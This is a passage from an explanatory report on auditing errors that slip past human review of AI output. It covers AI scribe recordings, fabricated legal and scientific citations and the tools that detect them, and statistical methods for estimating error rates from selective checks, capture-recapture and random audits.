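### Deleted recordings

Many providers don't keep the recordings. In Hawaii, the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days, and Kaiser Permanente does not retain the audio. O'Kane and colleagues write that practice varies by product and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Once the recording and transcript are deleted, nobody can repeat the 2018 comparison.

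The privacy reasons for deletion are strong. Unlike a doctor's dictation, a recorded visit may include a patient describing an addiction or violence at home. Some of the patients and doctors van Linschoten and colleagues interviewed worried about where the transcripts were stored, whether anyone deleted them, and data breaches, although most were not particularly concerned. In one study that O'Kane and colleagues review, 81.6% of patients consented to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Some patients also say they would hold back sensitive information while a scribe was recording. Keeping every recording for years could therefore make the notes less complete. It could also bias the audit, since patients who refused would not be in the sample.

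A small random audit would need much less storage. A group the size of Hawaii's could draw 400 signed notes over three months, about 1.6% of the total, and check each one before the 30-day deletion. Doctors wouldn't know in advance which notes the auditors would choose. If 8% of the sampled notes contained an escaped error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 11%. Following errors beyond 30 days would require some patients to agree to longer storage.

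Auditors of legal briefs rarely face this problem, because most court filings are public and anyone with a legal database can check years later whether a cited case exists.

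## Fabricated citations: counting those caught and searching for the rest

Lawyers cite past court decisions in their briefs, the written arguments they submit to a judge, and scientists cite past papers in their own. Chatbots sometimes invent these sources, with plausible names, dates and page numbers. If the person who signs the document doesn't notice, the invented source is an escaped error. It is also one of the easiest errors to recognise later, because a reader can check whether the cited case or paper exists.

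The known number of fabricated citations in law comes from a list of cases in which a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it, whereas in science, researchers have searched millions of finished papers for them.

### What gets onto the list of court cases

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of similar decisions from around the world. The database includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on invented material. An accusation from the other side isn't enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions for judges' own rulings, such as a Scottish tribunal judgment with apparently made-up quotations, which the tribunal blamed on correspondence between two judges,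 not on AI.

By October 2026 the database listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, as Demir reported in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Most involve people who represented themselves. No professional signed off on those filings, so they don't show how well lawyers review AI output. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), Hicks reports more than 800 decisions involving licensed lawyers, a little over a third of the list.

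Even those 800 are only an approximate count of escaped AI errors. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined the 114 American entries that involved lawyers in October 2025. Only 34 identified the AI tool. In the others, the AI's role was often inferred from the kind of mistake, but people made up citations, though rarely, before chatbots existed. One lawyer accounted for four of the 114 cases, all within 30 days.

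Pfefferkorn also found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may file more AI-drafted briefs, so this figure doesn't show that they check their work less carefully.

### Why the list gives no error rate

Calculating an escape rate requires knowing how many AI-assisted filings lawyers have signed. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) shows how hard that is to estimate. Researchers ran an AI detector on complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from Santa Clara County, California. Depending on its settings, the detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints as AI-written.

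After calibrating their detectors, the researchers estimated that more than a third of the complaints showed signs of AI drafting. That estimate can't serve as the denominator for lawyers' briefs, because complaints usually cite few cases and KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the rise is concentrated among people without lawyers. The researchers also took their examples of AI writing from Charlotin's database, whose filings came from people who had failed to remove the AI's mistakes. A draft a lawyer had carefully edited might look quite different.

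The list of known errors is incomplete too. Before a fake citation is listed, someone has to notice it, the judge has to discuss it in a ruling, the ruling has to become publicly available, and Charlotin has to hear about it. If each of the first three steps happened half the time, only one fake in eight would be available for the list. Most rulings may never become available. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material, and …* (2025) notes that the overwhelming majority of American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear on Westlaw, a large subscription database of case law.

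Opposing lawyers often miss fake citations, even though they have a strong motive to find them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, a federal appeal from June 2026. Roughly half of the cases cited in one brief either did not exist or were attributed to the wrong court. The judges fined the lawyer $5,000. At the hearing, they asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed the errors, and suggested that it could have been more diligent.

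In a New York appeal, *Landberg v. City of New York*, the judges found that a brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten real ones. Two opposing lawyers had not pointed out these errors. The city's lawyer explained that she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned the city. If opposing lawyers can overlook this many errors in one brief, they presumably also miss many briefs that contain only one fabricated citation.

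More than half of the entries date from 2026, but that growth has at least three possible causes. Lawyers may be using AI more, or the AI's drafts may contain more errors. Judges and opponents may also be checking more, in which case more errors would be caught even if the filings were no worse.

There is some evidence for the last two. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight versions of ChatGPT, released from late 2023 to late 2025, on the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of citations that were fabricated, or that attached the wrong name to a real case, fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, which gives lawyers more to check. Meanwhile, according to the UIC Law Library, courts have begun telling lawyers to check their opponents'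 citations and report any errors. The count therefore can't show whether lawyers' own checking has improved or worsened. It can't supply a catch rate either, because a fake that a lawyer deletes before filing leaves no public trace.

### Searching scientific papers

A search of published papers can find fabricated citations that nobody has reported. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the best-known search in *The Lancet* in 2026. They checked 2.5 million open-access biomedical articles from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277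 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Most references include an identifier, such as a DOI, a permanent code for a publication. Topaz's group used software to look up each identifier and compare the record with the reference. If they didn't match, further checks removed likely false alarms. The software then searched four databases for each remaining work, and the researchers classed it as fabricated only if none of them had it.

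CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 91% of the references the system flagged as fabricated in a validation sample really were. If that rate holds for all 4,046 flagged references, about 360 are false alarms. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers did not estimate how many fakes the search missed. They checked 97.1 million of about 126 million references and left out those without a suitable identifier, so they would have missed any fake without one.

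At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected articles, leaving about 45 with a correction, a retraction or some other response. If medicine counted fake citations through official action, as the law does, it would know of only those 45 or so. If the same 1.6% discovery rate applied in law, the 800 known lawyer cases would imply a total of 50,000. The known cases alone can't rule out that figure, but it isn't an estimate, because lawsuits, unlike journal articles, have an opponent with a reason to check the citations.

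### Two very different totals

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a much larger number. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's group also used, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three preprint servers where researchers post work before peer review. Some real references go unmatched because their titles contain typing errors or no database covers them. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the unmatched share before chatbots came into wide use and counted only the later increase above that share as fabricated.

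By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year after their data stopped in August.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's group found there in more than three years. Part of the gap comes from what each group counts as fabricated. Topaz's group had to identify each fake, which it could do only if the reference had an identifier that led to the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues infer a total from the rise in unmatched titles, without identifying which references are fake.

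That total depends on the pre-chatbot baseline staying the same. The estimated 8,140 fabrications are 0.27% of a month's references, which puts the monthly total at about three million references. If the share of real references that fail to match had risen by 0.1 percentage points since 2022, perhaps because authors were citing more obscure reports, about 3,000 of the 8,140 would be real. Zhao and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound because they count only invented titles. They also found a higher rate in papers whose wording suggested AI use. Still, two careful searches of much the same archive differ by a factor of about 30 for 2025, so nobody yet knows the rate of fabricated references in medicine to within a factor of ten.

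### How many get past reviewers and editors

When a scientist uses a chatbot to write a reference list, the author is the first person who should catch a fake citation. Searching finished papers cannot show how many fakes authors removed, but it does provide some evidence about the next check, by editors and peer reviewers.

Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This is close to the rate at which journals miss fabricated references, but it covers only papers that were eventually published, so it leaves out any that editors rejected for their fake references. They also estimate that arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists, let through 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted there.

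Machine learning researchers should know the problem better than most, but they have also missed fabricated citations when reviewing papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. One citation listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". The data came from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software and whose staff had confirmed each case by hand.

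The result doesn't prove that 53 review panels overlooked a fake. GPTZero scanned accepted papers, which authors can revise before publication, so some of the citations may have been added after review. Ansari also found at least one of the fakes in an early version of a different paper, from which a chatbot or a person could have copied it.

### When a search finds fakes that aren't there

Most references that a search flags are real. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three language-technology conference series. Their software flagged 2,950 as possibly containing a fabricated citation. They checked these by hand and confirmed 295, or a tenth. About 5% of papers with one flagged citation contained a fabricated one, compared with 61% of papers with four. In a search of computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026)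 narrowed 464 suspect references to 30.

In January 2026, İlter published an unchecked finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how the figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown, İlter re-examined the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), puts the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012.

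The first audit extracted the references from PDF files. This often removed the space between a DOI and the next word, so the software looked up a DOI that didn't exist and recorded the reference as fabricated. The software also mistook fragments of tables for references. For the second audit, İlter used the papers' source files and reviewed the 326 remaining doubtful references individually.

None of the 939 citations that the first audit had labeled phantoms was fabricated. At least 652 were real works that the second audit verified automatically, and another 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists. The first audit had also missed all 13 fabricated citations, nine of which were in papers from which it had failed to extract any citations.

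Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. Two had the correct identifier for the paper they distorted, so a tool that only tested whether the link worked would have passed them.

İlter calculated the new estimate's 95% confidence interval, 0.08% to 0.25%, as if the references were independent. But 11 of the 13 fakes came from two papers, so a different set of 50 papers could easily have produced a rate outside that range. İlter did the manual checks with help from an AI assistant, and nobody independently repeated them.

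### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A search tool makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of fabricated references that it flags, and its specificity is the share of real references that it correctly leaves alone. The references it flags are a mixture of the two:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

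true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% checks 100,000 references, of which 140 (0.14%) are fabricated. It flags 126 of the fabricated references and 999 of the 99,860 real ones. That is about 1.1% of all references, eight times the true fabrication rate, and only about one flag in nine is correct. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.01125 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0014.

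The correction works only if the specificity is known very precisely. For the same tool and the same 1.1% flagged, the formula gives a true rate of 0.03% if the auditor believes the specificity is 98.9%, and 0.25% if the auditor believes it is 99.1%. At 98.8%, the estimate is negative. An error in sensitivity matters far less. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 0.14% to 0.16%.

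Zhao and colleagues make a version of this correction. They use the share of unmatched citations in papers from before chatbots as the false-alarm rate, which is why a small change in that baseline would matter so much.

Published tools are much less accurate than the one in the example. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, of which 33 were fabricated or otherwise faulty. The last column below applies each tool's results to a collection in which 0.14% of references are fabricated.

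| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of references it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 72% | 28% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 61% | 39% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 52% | 48% |
| RefChecker | 97% | 49% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 25% | 75% |

HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so on this test its flags didn't distinguish between the two, and the formula would give a meaningless result. The test used only three documents. HalRef is designed for papers in one conference's format, which may partly explain its poor result. These tools can still help an author willing to look up every flagged reference, but their raw counts can't measure how common fabrication is.

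### Legal errors that checkers miss

A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to notice that it does not support the point it is cited for. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involve a real authority miscited in this way.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton built a test called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI can do this checking. It contains 1,300 short passages. The researchers took 1,000 from appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have written them, and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a court decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

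The best system at finding errors was GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with tools for searching the web and legal databases. It found 84.4% of the errors overall, but did much worse on one kind.

| Kind of error | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | More than 80% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | More than 80% |
| The case is real but the page number is wrong | 52.8% |
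| The quotation is not in the case | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the point | 83.2% |

Wrong page numbers were hard to detect, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering, which comes from commercial publishers. A better model would have the same difficulty without a subscription.

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, even though about a quarter of the citations in the dataset were wrong. That share would be even lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are presumably rarer. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used the Opus 4.8 model, 76.1% of its flags were correct, but it found only 62.8% of the errors.

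Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free case-law database that the systems searched. It had no match for 132 correct citations in the test. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these as fabricated, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds. İlter's re-audit avoided this mistake by never treating a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist.

As in the experiment with patient messages, the results depend on whether the planted errors resemble natural ones. Liu and colleagues created non-existent citations by changing a volume or page number to something implausible, but the citations that chatbots invent usually look more convincing. They created misquotations by swapping one or two words for synonyms, which is probably harder to spot than a quotation that a chatbot invented outright.

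### What a random audit of court filings would take

Nobody appears to have published a random audit of citations in court filings. The Stanford study of complaints comes closest, but it measured AI use and did not check whether the cited cases were real.

An auditor could start with briefs that lawyers filed in US federal courts, because one system holds them all. That system, PACER, charges by the page, and a long brief can run to nearly 200 pages with over 1,000 citations. State courts handle most cases but have no equivalent national collection. Canada might be an easier place to start. Its free database, CanLII, has nearly all court judgments since 2001, so a missing recent case is much stronger evidence of a fake there.

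An auditor could take a random sample of briefs and use software to look up every citation in CourtListener, which can match more than 18 million citations. The auditor would then search for the missing ones in Westlaw or another commercial database, and a lawyer would examine any still missing. Lawyers would also read a smaller random selection of the real cases to check whether each decision supported the point it was cited for. The sample of briefs would have to be large, because if one brief in 200 contained a fake citation, 1,000 briefs would include only about five with fakes.

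The auditor should run the same search on briefs from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The results would show how often lawyers make such mistakes without AI and how often the search itself goes wrong. Liu and colleagues' system found more than ten mistyped citations in the old briefs they had assumed were clean.

Such an audit would give the share of all lawyers' briefs that contain a fabricated citation. To turn that into an escape rate, the auditor would also need to know how many of the briefs involved AI. Suppose 0.5% of briefs contain a fabricated citation and AI produced every fabrication. If lawyers used AI for a third of all briefs, 1.5% of the AI-assisted briefs contain a fabrication, but if they used it for two thirds, only 0.75% do. Some courts require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, and an audit in those courts could use the disclosures to count AI-assisted briefs,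 though lawyers who don't check an AI's citations may also fail to disclose that they used it.

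## What the cases share and how an estimate can be corrected

The seven methods measure different things, and only comparison with a recording can give the AI error rate, the miss rate and the escape rate together.

| Method | What it observes | What it can estimate | Delay | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers after a normal screen | Later diagnoses, then a rereading of the old image | Escape rate | One to three years or more | Too high if every later cancer counts as an error; too low because it omits missed cancers found at the next screen |
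| Second readings | Disagreement with a signed report | Escape rate, if the AI draft survives | A day to several years | Too low if colleagues are reluctant to criticise; too high if the second reader always counts as right |
| Appeals | Denials that someone contested and the insurer reversed | None of the four rates; only a range for reversible denials | Days to months | Too low as a share of all denials; too high as a share of appeals |
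| Review-time logs | Seconds from opening to signing | None of the four rates; only a limit on how many outputs had a real check | None | Limit too high if windows sit open; too low if reviewers work elsewhere |
| Planted errors | Whether reviewers remove errors that testers inserted | Miss rate | As long as the test takes | Too low if planted errors are more common or more obvious than natural ones |
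| Recordings | The draft and the signed note, each against the recording | AI error rate, miss rate, escape rate | Days, if the audit precedes deletion | Too low, because auditors overlook errors too |
| Citation searches | Citations that match no real source | Escape rate, if auditors know which documents used AI | Any time after publication | Too high before hand-checking; often too low after it |

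Calculating the discovery rate takes two counts, one of the errors people already know about and one from a thorough search, so none of these methods gives the rate by itself. Two of the cases have both counts. A random audit found that insurers had reversed about a fifth of their improper denials, and a search of biomedical papers found that publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the articles with fabricated references. Those rates differ more than tenfold, so a discovery rate from one profession can't be used to scale up the known errors in another.

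### Why known counts are usually too low

An escaped error becomes known only when somebody has both a reason to look for it and the means to recognise it, and often no single person has both. A patient has good reason to want a misread scan corrected but can't read the scan. The radiologist who opens it a year later could recognise the mistake but may be looking for something else. Opposing lawyers have both the reason and the means, yet they still overlook invented cases.

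Known errors are also an unrepresentative sample. A pharmacist may query an impossible dose, but is unlikely to ask about a symptom that the note leaves out. A list of known errors is therefore a poor guide to how many errors escape review and which kinds escape most often.

Checkers who work the same way as the first reviewer tend to miss the same errors. Each shared miss counts as agreement and lowers the measured error rate, just as a correct report would.

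An organisation that has deleted the AI's original output will report very few AI errors if it counts only those it can trace to the software, and too many if it attributes every error in its signed documents to the software.

The people who hold the records may also be liable for what they show. The public learned about PxDx's review times because journalists examined internal Cigna documents, and the families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get documents on how naviHealth evaluated its staff. A company that audits its reviewers and finds a 2% escape rate has created evidence that a plaintiff can ask for. Companies therefore have a clear incentive not to create such evidence, as Axon did when it decided not to keep drafts of police reports. This doesn't show that either insurer avoided auditing its reviewers.

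### Why some figures are too high

Checks that target doubtful outputs usually find a higher error rate than checks of the other outputs would. Insurance appeals are the most extreme example. Hindsight and treating every disagreement as an error also inflate the count, and automated searches add false alarms.

Upward and downward biases can cancel out. A second reader who misses half of the errors but wrongly disputes an equal number of correct reports will get the right total from a partly wrong list. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the method was sound.

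### Correcting for selective verification

Suppose a hospital signs 10,000 AI-drafted notes, and software flags 1,000 of them as doubtful. Auditors check 800 of the flagged notes and 200 of the others. They find 82 errors, an error rate of 8.2% among the notes they checked. That rate is a poor estimate for all 10,000 notes because most of the checked notes had been flagged as doubtful. Dividing the 82 errors by all 10,000 notes gives 0.82%, which is also a poor estimate because it assumes that none of the unchecked notes is wrong.

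Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate a medical test, because they are more likely to order a biopsy for patients who test positive. In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction. As *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* sets out, it takes the proportions with and without disease among the checked patients in each group and applies them to the unchecked patients in the same group. For the hospital's notes, the calculation looks like this:

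| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed notes | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Notes checked | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 80 (10%) | 2 (1%) | 82 (8.2%) |
| Estimated errors in unchecked notes | 20 | 88 | 108 |
| Estimated errors in total | 100 | 90 | 190 (1.9%) |

In general,

error rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of outputs × error rate among the group's checked outputs).

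This is the same as weighting each checked note by the number of notes it represents. A checked note from the flagged group represents 1.25 notes (1,000 ÷ 800), and one from the other group represents 45 (9,000 ÷ 200).

The correction also lowers the estimate of how many errors the software detects. Among the checked notes, the software had flagged 80 of the 82 errors, which suggests that it detects 98% of them. After the correction, the estimate is 100 of 190, or 53%. A hospital that relied on the first figure might stop checking unflagged notes, which contain nearly half of the errors.

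The calculation rests on one assumption. Let *D* mean that an output is wrong, *V* that someone checked it, and *X* everything on record about it beforehand, such as a software flag. The assumption is that

P(*V* | *D*, *X*) = P(*V* | *X*).

In words, among outputs that look the same in the records, auditors are no more likely to check a wrong one than a right one. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". The name is confusing because the checks don't have to be random overall. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* gives the simplest case, in which the decision to check depends on the test result. In the hospital, that would mean only the flag affected which notes the auditors chose.

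If something else also affected the choice, the error rate within each group may be wrong. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes this point about doctors who consider other patient information besides the test result. The remedy is to record that information and sort by it too. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of this for three screening tests at once. A hospital could similarly sort notes by software flag, type of visit and whether the doctor edited the draft. But three yes-or-no factors make eight groups, and each group needs enough checked notes to estimate its error rate.

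Reweighting fails if the reason a case was checked is related to the error and nobody recorded that reason. Suppose the auditors picked the 200 unflagged notes because something in them looked odd, and found ten errors instead of two. The correction would apply that 5% rate to all 9,000 unflagged notes and estimate 550 errors in total, although the true number might still be 190. Checking more odd-looking notes would narrow the margin of error but leave the bias in place. If auditors instead skipped awkward cases, as some radiologists did at Lahey Hospital, the estimate would be too low.

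Insurance appeals show how large the failure can be. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed in 2019, but the random audit that year found only 13.3% of all denials improper. Part of that gap probably reflects which denials people chose to appeal, but the appeals can't be reweighted to correct for this because there is no public record of how strong each case was.

The method can't estimate errors in a group that nobody checked. An audit of denials, for example, provides no error rate to apply to approvals. When only a few items in a group were checked, the estimate is imprecise. Two errors in 200 notes are compatible with an error rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the hospital's total could be from about 110 to 420 even if the assumption holds and the count for flagged notes is exact.

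*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) proposes two newer methods that address the large standard errors of an earlier technique but still require the data to be missing at random.

An auditor who doubts the assumption can at least show how much it matters. If the unchecked notes were wrong half as often as the correction implies, the overall rate would be 1.4% instead of 1.9%. If they were wrong twice as often, it would be 3.0%. Checking a small random sample of these notes would show which rate is closest to the truth.

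### Estimating the errors that two reviewers both missed

When two reviewers check the same outputs separately, the overlap between their findings helps estimate how many errors both missed. This method is called capture-recapture and comes from wildlife counting. Error seeding is based on the same method, but uses planted errors in place of the first reviewer's findings.

Suppose the first reviewer finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same. The second reviewer found *m* of the first reviewer's *a* errors, which suggests a catch rate of *m* ÷ *a*. Dividing *b* by that catch rate gives

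estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

If one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. They have found 50 different errors, so both missed about ten.

The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reviewer found it. This is rarely true. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each reviewer catches 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and their catches are independent within each group.

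| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both, on average | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |

The estimate is 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, or about 62. Together the reviewers have found 57.5 different errors on average, so by this estimate about five remain, but the true number remaining is more than 42. An organisation relying on the estimate might well stop checking.

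The size of the bias depends on how closely the two reviewers' catch rates move together from one error to the next:

estimate ≈ true total × (average catch rate of A × average catch rate of B) ÷ (average of the two catch rates multiplied together for each error).

Here that is 100 × (0.45 × 0.45) ÷ 0.325 = 62. If both reviewers find the same errors hard, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top, so the estimate is too low. This can happen when reviewers share training, use the same software or read the same signed report.

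Reviewers with opposite strengths make the estimate too high instead of too low. In a set of 100 errors, half of them wrong doses and half missing symptoms, a pharmacist might catch 80% of the wrong doses but only 10% of the missing symptoms, and a family doctor the opposite. Each would find 45 errors, but on average only eight would be found by both, so the formula would estimate a total of 253 errors instead of 100.

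Sorting the errors by difficulty would solve the problem in principle. In the easy group, 40 × 40 ÷ 32 gives 50, and in the hard group, 5 × 5 ÷ 0.5 also gives 50. But the 0.5 is an average, and the reviewers would often have no hard errors in common, so the formula would require dividing by zero. A common variant avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. If each reviewer found five hard errors, this variant would estimate 35 in total with none in common and 17 with one in common.

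False alarms can hide the bias. If each reviewer also marks five correct passages as errors, and they choose different passages, the estimate rises from 62 to 77, which is closer to the truth only by accident. Someone therefore has to confirm each finding before the formula is used. Even with confirmed errors, if the reviewers are similar, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

### How large a random audit has to be

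A random audit avoids selective verification because the auditors check outputs chosen at random. It still needs a good reference standard, and auditors can make mistakes. The sample also has to be larger than many people expect, because errors are rare.

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If 1% of all outputs were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049). The audit therefore rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A hospital that signs 100,000 notes a year could still have nearly 1,000 faulty ones. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the sample size. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free outputs.

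To estimate a rate rather than rule one out, an auditor can use

sample size = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin².

For a rate of about 1% and a margin of half a percentage point either way, this gives 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005², or about 1,500 outputs. That sample would contain only about 15 errors. Halving the margin would take four times as many outputs.

Comparing two tools is harder still. If one has an escape rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, an audit would need about 4,700 outputs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The required sample hardly depends on the organisation's size, so a national insurer needs roughly as many outputs as a regional one, and audits are proportionally much more expensive for small clinics.

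These figures assume that the auditors sample from everyone's outputs. If they instead choose ten doctors to represent a system with hundreds and read 150 notes from each, they learn less, because notes by the same doctor tend to be similar. If the correlation between one doctor's notes is just 0.01, the 1,500 notes provide about as much information as 600 independent ones (1,500 ÷ (1 + 149 × 0.01)).

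The seven cases suggest several rules for running the audit. Someone outside the review team should draw the sample after sign-off, so that reviewers can't take extra care over the chosen outputs. Auditors shouldn't know who signed each output or how long the review took, and they shouldn't be able to skip difficult outputs. They should judge the signed version before seeing the AI's draft, then use the draft to work out where each error came from. A second auditor should repeat some of the work.

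Even a small false-alarm rate matters when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong, and auditors catch 80% of those but also fault 1% of the correct ones, the measured error rate will be about 1.8%. The correction for an imperfect citation detector works here too, but it requires a good estimate of how often auditors fault correct work.

### Sampling more heavily where errors are likely

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of outputs an auditor has to check. The auditor divides outputs into groups, samples a larger fraction of outputs from groups where errors are more likely, and weights each group's results by its share of all outputs. The arithmetic is the same as in the correction by Begg and Greenes, but the auditor samples at random within each group, so the correction's assumption holds by design.

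Suppose a tenth of a hospital's notes come from visits with an interpreter, and 5.5% of those notes contain an escaped error, compared with 0.5% of the others. The overall escape rate is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. The most efficient sample has about 300 notes from the interpreter visits and 840 from the rest. These 1,140 notes give the same margin of error as a simple random sample of about 1,500.

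The saving is only a quarter because the lower-risk group still contributes nearly half of the errors. If an auditor assumed that group was safe and read only 50 of its notes, finding no errors would still allow an error rate of nearly 6% in a group that makes up 90% of all notes.

The auditor also needs a guess at the error rates to choose the sample sizes. A bad guess makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every group has some chance of selection and the weights are right.

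### Combining experts with automated checks

Software can check every output but makes many mistakes. Experts make fewer but can read only a small sample. Prediction-powered inference uses the experts to measure how wrong the software is, then corrects the software's overall result:

estimate = software's flag rate for all outputs + (experts' error rate − software's flag rate) in the random sample.

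Suppose software flags 1,200 of 100,000 signed notes, or 1.2%. Experts then read a random sample of 600 notes. The software had flagged nine of these (1.5%), and the experts find errors in seven (1.17%). In the sample, the software's rate was 0.33 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all notes is 1.2% − 0.33% = 0.87%. This is lower than the experts' own 1.17% because, by chance, flagged notes made up a larger share of the sample than of all notes.

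The method doesn't require accurate software. Fox and colleagues found that making an AI checker's instructions more lenient multiplied the number of apparent errors, but such a change would affect both of the software's flag rates in the formula, so its effect would largely cancel out. The estimate would still be right when averaged over many samples.

The software's accuracy does affect how many notes the experts have to read. Suppose again that the true escape rate is 1% and the auditor wants a margin of half a percentage point. If the software catches 90% of the errors and three quarters of its flags are right, a little over 600 expert readings are enough, compared with about 1,500 without software. If it catches 80% but only a fifth of its flags are right, the formula gives more than 5,000, because the false alarms add so much random variation.

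The auditor can fix this by giving the software less weight, which means multiplying both of its flag rates by the same number between 0 and 1. For the less accurate software, the best weight is about 0.2, and the experts then need to read about 1,300 notes. So poor software helps a little if the auditor weights it properly, and does harm otherwise. The citation checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested would flag at least 28% of references in a typical collection, so the auditor would have to give them very little weight.

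The estimate still misses any error that the experts overlook. The sample they review must also come from the same outputs that the software checked. A correction from one hospital may be wrong for another, or for the same hospital after the vendor updates the AI scribe.

### The records an audit needs

An organisation can't run these calculations later unless it keeps the right records from the start. The minimum is:

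- the total number of signed outputs;
- the AI's output exactly as the reviewer first saw it, with the software version and any score or warning;
- the signed output and the name of the person who signed it;
- the source material, such as the recording or scan, for at least a random sample;
- the times when the reviewer opened the output, first edited it and signed it;
- the reason for each later check (random draw, complaint or software flag) and its result, including checks that found nothing wrong;
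- an identifier that links each output to later corrections, appeals or diagnoses.

Most of this takes little storage, but the source material takes more and raises the privacy problems that lead many providers to delete recordings of clinic visits. Reweighting depends on the reason for each check, which is easy to record at the time and nearly impossible to reconstruct later.

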